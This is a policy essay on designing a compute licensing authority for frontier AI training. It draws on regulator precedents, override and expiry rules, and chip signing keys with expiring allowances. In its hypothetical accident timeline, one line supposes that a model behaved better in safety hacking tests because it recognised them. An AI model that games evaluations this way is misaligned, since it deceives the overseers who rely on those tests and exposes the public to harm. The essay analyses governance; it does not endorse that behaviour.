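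*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to testing whether poor work leads to abolition. It covers British executive agencies, which carry out ministers' policies and have published targets, between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted media attention, and the replacements performed no better. But missing a target for processing passports is a much smaller failure than overlooking a dangerous reactor, and ministers control executive agencies directly. The study therefore doesn't show that an authority insulated from ministers could survive a disaster.

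### Reading the cases together

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the closest precedent for an authority that refuses too much. Its members, who served fixed terms, decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become major airlines, and it approved none. It did not control airlines that flew only within one state, as some did in California and Texas. In the mid-1970s a passenger could fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco for less than half the fare from Boston to Washington, a slightly longer trip. Senate hearings publicised the comparison. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984, so the United States, unlike Japan, abolished most of the power along with the agency.

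| Body and alleged mistake | How people learned of it | What happened to the body |
|---|---|---|
| NRC: lax before Three Mile Island | Accident and inquiry | Kept its independence; stronger chairman |
| Japan's nuclear agency: lax before Fukushima | Accident and inquiry | Abolished; a more independent body replaced it |
| Office of Thrift Supervision: lax before 2008 | Bank failures | Abolished; other regulators took over |
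| Civil Aeronautics Board: refused new airlines | Cheaper fares within two states | Abolished, with most of its powers |
| FDA: slow to approve drugs | Comparison with Britain, then protests | Kept its veto; gained fees and faster routes |
| NRC: too cautious since the 1970s | Few new reactors, a disputed measure | Still exists; lost its independence |
| Federal Reserve: misread inflation | Monthly statistics | Kept its powers; later pressure had other causes |

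A government may abolish a regulator after either kind of mistake, but none of these governments did so merely for one bad decision. Japan's agency and the Office of Thrift Supervision already had a reputation for being too close to the firms they regulated. Congress turned against the Civil Aeronautics Board because lawmakers no longer believed in controlling fares at all. Reorganisation was milder and more common, and it sometimes left the regulator stronger.

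Loss of independence is the outcome least connected with proven error. Hanson lost his post although nobody had shown that the NRC had wrongly refused a reactor, and the dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission did not follow an alleged error either. An authority could therefore lose its independence in the same way without making an error, or keep it after several errors if the president had other priorities.

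Supporters can also help an agency survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares the Civil Aeronautics Board and two other agencies that Congress abolished with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived the same kind of attack. The endowment had an active network of supporters who defended it. A compute authority would have trouble building such a network, since the companies that know it best would be its applicants.

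We cannot tell from these cases how much a mistake raises the risk of abolition. Three of the seven bodies closed, but agencies also close when they have done nothing wrong. On Lewis's figures, a regulatory commission with fixed terms has about a 21% chance of ending within ten years. At that rate, three or more of seven such commissions would end within a decade about one time in six, even if none had made a mistake. A proper test would need a list of every serious regulatory error, including those with no consequences for the regulator, and a comparable group of regulators that had not erred.

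The selection also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Accidents lead to inquiries, so a list of known errors will include most of the disastrous approvals and few of the needless refusals. The airline board's needless refusals were noticed because airlines in two states were outside its control, and the FDA's delays were noticed because Britain approved drugs separately. Nobody could make such a comparison for a worldwide compute authority, so its wrongful refusals would probably go unnoticed.

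## Can an authority be designed to survive its own errors?

Politicians decided what to do with their nuclear and banking regulators soon after the accidents, when the public was angry and blame was still in dispute. A legislature that creates a compute authority could settle much of this before anyone knows which company or party the arrangements will favour. It could name an outside investigator, let elected politicians publicly overrule the authority's members, and make its powers expire on a fixed date and shrink in stages after a serious error.

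### An inquiry by a separate body

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates their accidents. The NTSB licenses no airlines and writes no rules for them, so it has no earlier approvals to defend. In 1975, Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because the board might have to criticise the department.

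In 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. The fire began in a cargo hold that had no smoke detectors or extinguishers. The NTSB had recommended both after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided that they cost too much. The NTSB therefore listed the FAA's failure to require them among the causes of the crash, and the FAA then required them.

The ValuJet case also shows the main weakness of this model, which is that the FAA was free to ignore the NTSB's recommendation for eight years. The NTSB also typically takes one to two years to investigate a major accident. The invented authority would vote on 10 to 20 more applications in that time, so its investigators would need to publish early findings within about a month, as the NTSB usually does. They would also depend on the developer for most of the evidence. The NTSB depends on manufacturers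 and airlines in a similar way, and it lets them help with the technical work but excludes their lawyers and insurers.

If such a body investigated only accidents, it would find only wrongful approvals, which could make the authority's members even more cautious. The statute could correct this by having it review refusals too. The careful authority in the earlier example refuses about 12 applications in ten years, so the investigators could examine every one. They could not show that a refused model would have been safe, but they could find out whether the members had misread the evidence.

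The US Congress might be able to protect the investigators from dismissal, because the Supreme Court distinguished investigative work from executive power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. But President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, a year before the ruling.

### A public override

Canada's government can overrule its central bank, but it must do so publicly. Under section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister can issue a written directive after consulting the governor and getting cabinet approval. The directive must be in specific terms and cover a stated period, and the bank has to follow it. The government must publish it at once and put it before Parliament within 15 days, or within the next 15 sitting days if Parliament is not sitting.

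The override power dates from 1967 and grew out of a dispute between the government and the bank's governor, James Coyne. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, recount that in 1961 the government introduced a bill declaring Coyne's job vacant. The House of Commons passed it and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the post only on condition that the law made clear who had the final say. The demand for an override therefore came from a central banker, who presumably preferred a published instruction to a campaign to remove him.

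Issuing a directive to the Bank of Canada would damage the government, since people understand that the governor would resign at once. According to the Fraser Institute's *Ottawa threatening Bank of Canada's independent image*, no government had ever issued one.

New Zealand's government can override its central bank by changing the bank's goal instead of a particular decision. Under the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, the government can issue an order giving the bank a different economic objective for up to 12 months, and can extend the period. Parliament can cancel the order. The law also addresses less visible pressure. The minister can direct the bank to trade in foreign currency, but if this would conflict with the bank's economic objective, the bank can decline until the government changes the objective by a published order.

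New Zealand's model suits a compute authority better than Canada's. An interest rate decision affects everyone who borrows or saves, but approval of a training run benefits the applicant far more than anyone else, so a minister who could order a single approval could do one company a very large favour. Under New Zealand's model, the minister could change the legal limit on risk for a year but could not order the authority's members to approve a particular company's run.

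With only ten applications a year, though, a minister could write a general order to fit one of them. The statute could prevent the most obvious abuse by making any order that loosens the standard apply only to applications filed afterwards. An order that tightens it could take effect immediately, because a delayed run does less lasting damage than a dangerous model.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress could therefore rarely strike down an authority's order that the president supported.

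### Powers that expire unless the legislature renews them

A renewal date gives later legislatures a say in an institution they did not create. The Canadian government and the Bank of Canada agreed on a 2% inflation target in 1995 and have renewed it every five years since. Kronick and colleagues value the cycle because it makes the bank study the alternatives regularly, but they think the 2021 renewal opened the way to other goals, including maximum employment. For a compute authority, each renewal would give developers a scheduled chance to ask for a higher threshold or a softer standard.

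Legislatures also miss deadlines. Congress must periodically renew the charter of the Export-Import Bank, an American agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The bank's opponents let the charter lapse on 1 July 2015, and it could make no new loans until Congress renewed the charter in December. For more than three years after that, until May 2019, it could approve only deals of $10 million or less, because the Senate had not confirmed enough directors for a quorum.

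In New Zealand, the central bank and the minister agree on the bank's spending every five years, and if they miss the deadline for a new agreement, the old limits continue. This protects the bank from sabotage but weakens the deadline. In the US, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's authorisation expired in 2013, but Congress kept funding it for years.

If the legislature missed its deadline to vote on renewing a compute authority's powers, those powers could continue for one more year, after which the authority could approve no new training runs until the legislature voted. This would keep opponents from ending the authority by delaying a vote for a few weeks, and would also keep its supporters from avoiding a vote forever.

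### Suspension by stages

Governments sometimes take over part of a failing body's work and return it later. In February 2015, after an inquiry into how Rotherham council in northern England had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation, the British government sent commissioners to run much of the council. It returned the council's powers in steps between 2016 and 2018, starting with services that had failed less badly. Abolishing the council would have been quicker, but the government would have had to build a replacement while children still needed protection.

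In Rotherham, unelected commissioners took over decisions from elected councillors, which weakened input legitimacy for more than three years. An authority of appointed experts has less input legitimacy to lose, but its members would be hard to replace, since few people are both qualified and independent of the industry.

The statute could provide two stages for the compute authority. In the first, an approval would need six of the seven votes instead of four. The members would keep their posts and could refuse runs as before. In the second, a three-person reserve panel that the legislature had chosen in advance would take over the decisions. Either stage would end after 180 days unless the legislature extended it.

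Under the earlier assumptions about the members' accuracy, the six-vote rule would let the authority approve fewer than one dangerous run in 100,000, but it would also refuse 15% of safe runs, compared with 0.3% under the four-vote rule. These figures depend on the members' errors being independent, which is least realistic after an accident, when all seven members are likely to be worried about the same thing. The rule could therefore easily refuse more than 15% of safe runs.

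### When nobody can decide

When a council is suspended, someone else can keep its libraries open. It is harder to decide what should happen when a compute authority is suspended, because developers will either run large training jobs without its permission or not run them at all.

If the permission is a legal document, whether training runs are legal after the authority fails depends on how it fails. When four of its seven seats are empty, it cannot approve anything, so every run above the threshold is illegal. If the legislature repeals the statute, every run becomes legal because none needs permission. Politicians angry about the same mistake could therefore ban all runs above the threshold or allow them all, depending on whether they emptied the seats or repealed the law.

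Chips that check signatures would still stop when their allowance ran out, even after the law was repealed. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed such chips around an allowance because nobody can reliably send them a message to stop. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the message. The only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires, so the chip has to stop unless the authority renews its permission.

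Abolishing the authority could then disable the chips by accident. Petrie warns that destroying all the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The same would happen if the members resigned and nobody inherited their keys. A successor would need the old keys, because in Petrie's main design the manufacturer builds the matching public keys into the circuits, so new ones would not work. *Resourced Authority* (2026) concludes more generally that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. A law that abolished the seven-member authority without transferring its keys would leave the members, in practice, in charge of the chips.

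#### Who gains from each default

If an application is refused whenever the authority fails to decide, people who want to stop frontier training altogether would benefit, as would anyone who can paralyse the authority. A president could halt the industry by dismissing four members and not replacing them. Developers that already have the best models would also gain, since rivals could not train better ones. So would foreign companies outside the system and owners of older chips, which, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), would keep running for years with few or no such controls.

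If a training run is approved by default when the authority fails to decide, developers gain most when the authority is least able to act. A company that expected to be refused would have a reason to delay appointments, keep the members busy with lawsuits and lobby for the authority's suspension. A president who wanted a particular run approved could dismiss enough members to remove the quorum, without needing anyone to vote for it.

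A rough calculation supports the stricter default for short periods. Over a 90-day closure, the authority would normally receive two or three applications. If each developer had 100,000 chips standing idle, at $2 an hour each, the closure would cost about $1.1 billion. Letting the runs go ahead without review would carry a 2.5% chance of a disaster, assuming as before that 2% of applications are dangerous and half of the dangerous models do visible harm. The closure is therefore worthwhile if a disaster would cost more than about $45 billion. That threshold would be higher if the calculation included the delay to useful models, and lower if dangerous runs were more common than assumed, as the accident may indicate.

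The stricter default looks much worse for long closures, because the harm grows every day and reaches many people who had nothing to do with the mistake. Hardware proposals therefore include defaults between the two. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could run at reduced capacity, instead of shutting down, when its licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for graded control partly because a complete shutdown would also disrupt unrelated work on the same system.

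*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a baseline set of rules that chips would fall back on. Small clusters could still run anything, and clusters of any size could run models that the authorities had already signed as safe. If the authority collapsed, a hospital could keep using an approved model, but a developer could not begin a new frontier run. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chips.

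#### Rules that only a quorum can change

The number of signatures required also determines what happens when governments disagree. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, a run stops only if all of them refuse. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a deadlock over changing the general rules on the chips leaves the old rules in force, because a majority can extend them.

Aarne and Petrie also found problems with such extensions. Suppose the seven members agree to tighten the rules, but one signature is enough to extend the old ones. One member could secretly sign an extension for a favoured company, whose chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. If an extension needed six signatures, any two members could threaten to let the rules expire and shut down every chip. Requiring four signatures would prevent any one or two members from doing either. Aarne and Petrie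 also suggest locking each signing key inside a processor that numbers its signatures and cannot produce two that conflict, though they leave the details to later research.

The danger is greater between states. If any one government could block an extension, the stricter default would let a government that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips switch off its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. With three major powers, a majority rule would prevent this but would let any two make demands of the third.

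*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) estimated that licensing through firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year but would be vulnerable to tampering, and that more secure versions needed several years of research. Until then, what happens when the authority cannot act would depend on the law. The statute should therefore state that a vacancy or suspension stops new large runs but does not affect existing models, and that the reserve panel takes over if fewer than four members remain.

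### An approval that goes wrong

Suppose the authority approves the run of 3 × 10^26 operations by four votes to three. The developer trains and releases the model. Some months later criminals use it to shut down hospital computer systems, and 200 patients die. Thirty days after the attack, a second developer applies for a run of the same size.

#### Without the safeguards

The authority first investigates itself. The four members who voted yes have a strong incentive to find that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and the three who voted no to find the opposite. The developer publishes the test results that help its case. By the time the second application arrives, legislators have heard several accounts and can't tell which is accurate.

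What happens to the second application then depends on who acts first. If the members are still in place, they must decide within 90 days, and they will probably refuse, since a second wrongful approval would end their careers. If the president dismisses four of them, the remaining three cannot approve any run, however safe. If the legislature abolishes the authority, the second developer can start immediately, although nobody has reviewed its application. Legislators would have a better mandate than the members, so the decision might gain input legitimacy. But nobody would have established whether the second plan has the same fault as the first, which is what the public most needs to know.

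#### With the safeguards

| Days after the attack | What happens | Who decides | Effect on legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The investigators confirm that an approved model contributed to the deaths, which starts the six-vote rule | Separate inquiry body, applying a test in the statute | Output: fewer dangerous approvals, more refusals of safe runs |
| 30 | The second developer applies, and staff begin their review | Authority's staff | Throughput: the usual procedure continues |
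| 33 | Early findings: the model had behaved better in the authority's hacking tests because it recognised them | Separate inquiry body | Throughput: stronger, since nobody judges their own work |
| 60 | An order requires stricter tests for 12 months | Minister; the legislature may cancel it | Input: stronger. Throughput: weaker for a developer whose rules change after it applied |
| 120 | Five members vote yes and two vote no, so the run fails | Authority's members | Output: possibly a wrongful refusal |
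| 183 | The six-vote rule ends | Legislature, if it wants an extension | Input: stronger |
| About 500 | The final report appears, and the legislature votes early on renewing the authority | Inquiry body, then legislature | Input and throughput: stronger. Output: weaker if the vote makes members timid |

The second developer loses a run that five of seven members wanted to approve, and it can fairly say that it is being penalized for someone else's mistake. But it knows which tests failed, and it can apply again with better tests on day 183, under the four-vote rule. Without the safeguards, it might have faced a permanent ban or received no review.

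The six-vote rule would affect other developers sooner. With nine approvals a year and runs lasting 117 days, about three runs are under way at any time. If the chips receive their allowance in four parts, each run will need new signatures within 29 days, so two worried members could stop it partway through. The statute might keep the four-vote rule for these runs unless the investigators found that they shared the fault.

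The reserve panel does not appear in this version. It would take over if the early findings showed that members had hidden a staff warning, or if so many members resigned that four votes became impossible. Its three members would have a weaker mandate than the seven members they replaced, and voters would know little about them. But they could still sign for the chips, and a safe run could go ahead.

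None of these steps would bring back the 200 patients or settle whether the authority should exist. They would also give the members some protection they might not deserve. If the inquiry took 16 months and the legislature then lost interest, negligent members could keep their seats until their terms ended, so the final report should be able to recommend dismissal for misconduct.

### Does an override defeat the purpose of insulation?

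The usual argument against letting a minister override an authority is that legislatures insulate authorities because politicians will be tempted to interfere, and an override lets them. If overriding is easy, developers will go straight to the minister. The authority's members, knowing this, will stop refusing runs that the minister wants. The public may then never see an override, even though the minister is making the decisions.

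Australia argued for more than a year about whether its treasurer should keep the power to overrule the Reserve Bank on interest rates with the cabinet's support. According to the Parliament of Australia, no government had ever used the power, but an official review still recommended abolishing it as a risk to the bank's independence. The review said that inflation had been higher in countries where governments had intervened. The Australian Greens replied that interest rates are a political matter and that abolition would put independence ahead of accountability. Bernie Fraser, a former governor of the bank, called the power a "safety valve" and thought that removing it could invite other attempts to limit the bank's independence, as AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* (2024) reported. The government gave way, and InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green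 light* (2024) reported that the override would stay as an emergency power.

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) offers a formal counterpart to Fraser's argument. It models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but only by harming itself. In ordinary times this harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock the government would accept the harm, and the banker, foreseeing this, changes policy to avoid dismissal. The government gets most of the credibility of an independent bank and can still respond to a crisis.

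Suppose that a government would lose 10 points of public support by overruling the compute authority. It would accept a refusal that lost it 3 points and overturn one that lost it 50. If overruling lost the government no support, the authority would have no independence, and if it lost the government 1,000 points, the power to overrule might as well not exist. The objection is therefore right when overruling is easy, and the reply works only when overruling is politically damaging. Publication, a time limit and a vote in the legislature all make overruling harder.

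The model fits training runs imperfectly. Extreme economic shocks are rare and fairly easy to recognise, so a penalty for overriding the authority can deter interference in ordinary disagreements while still allowing a response to an emergency. When the country's leading AI company is refused a run, a government may feel almost as much pressure as it would in a real emergency, and it may feel it every year. If so, no penalty could do both. This is the best reason to prevent an override from affecting applications already filed, since a company that lobbied for one would have to wait and reapply in competition with everyone else.

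A strong deterrent also works only if there is no easier way to get the same result. In the United States, a president who can probably dismiss the members at will has little need for a published order that Congress might criticise. Congress could deter dismissals by making any removal without a stated cause trigger the six-vote rule. A president who replaced four members to win one approval would then still be two votes short. This would not restrain a president who wanted to stop every run, because an authority without enough members cannot approve any.
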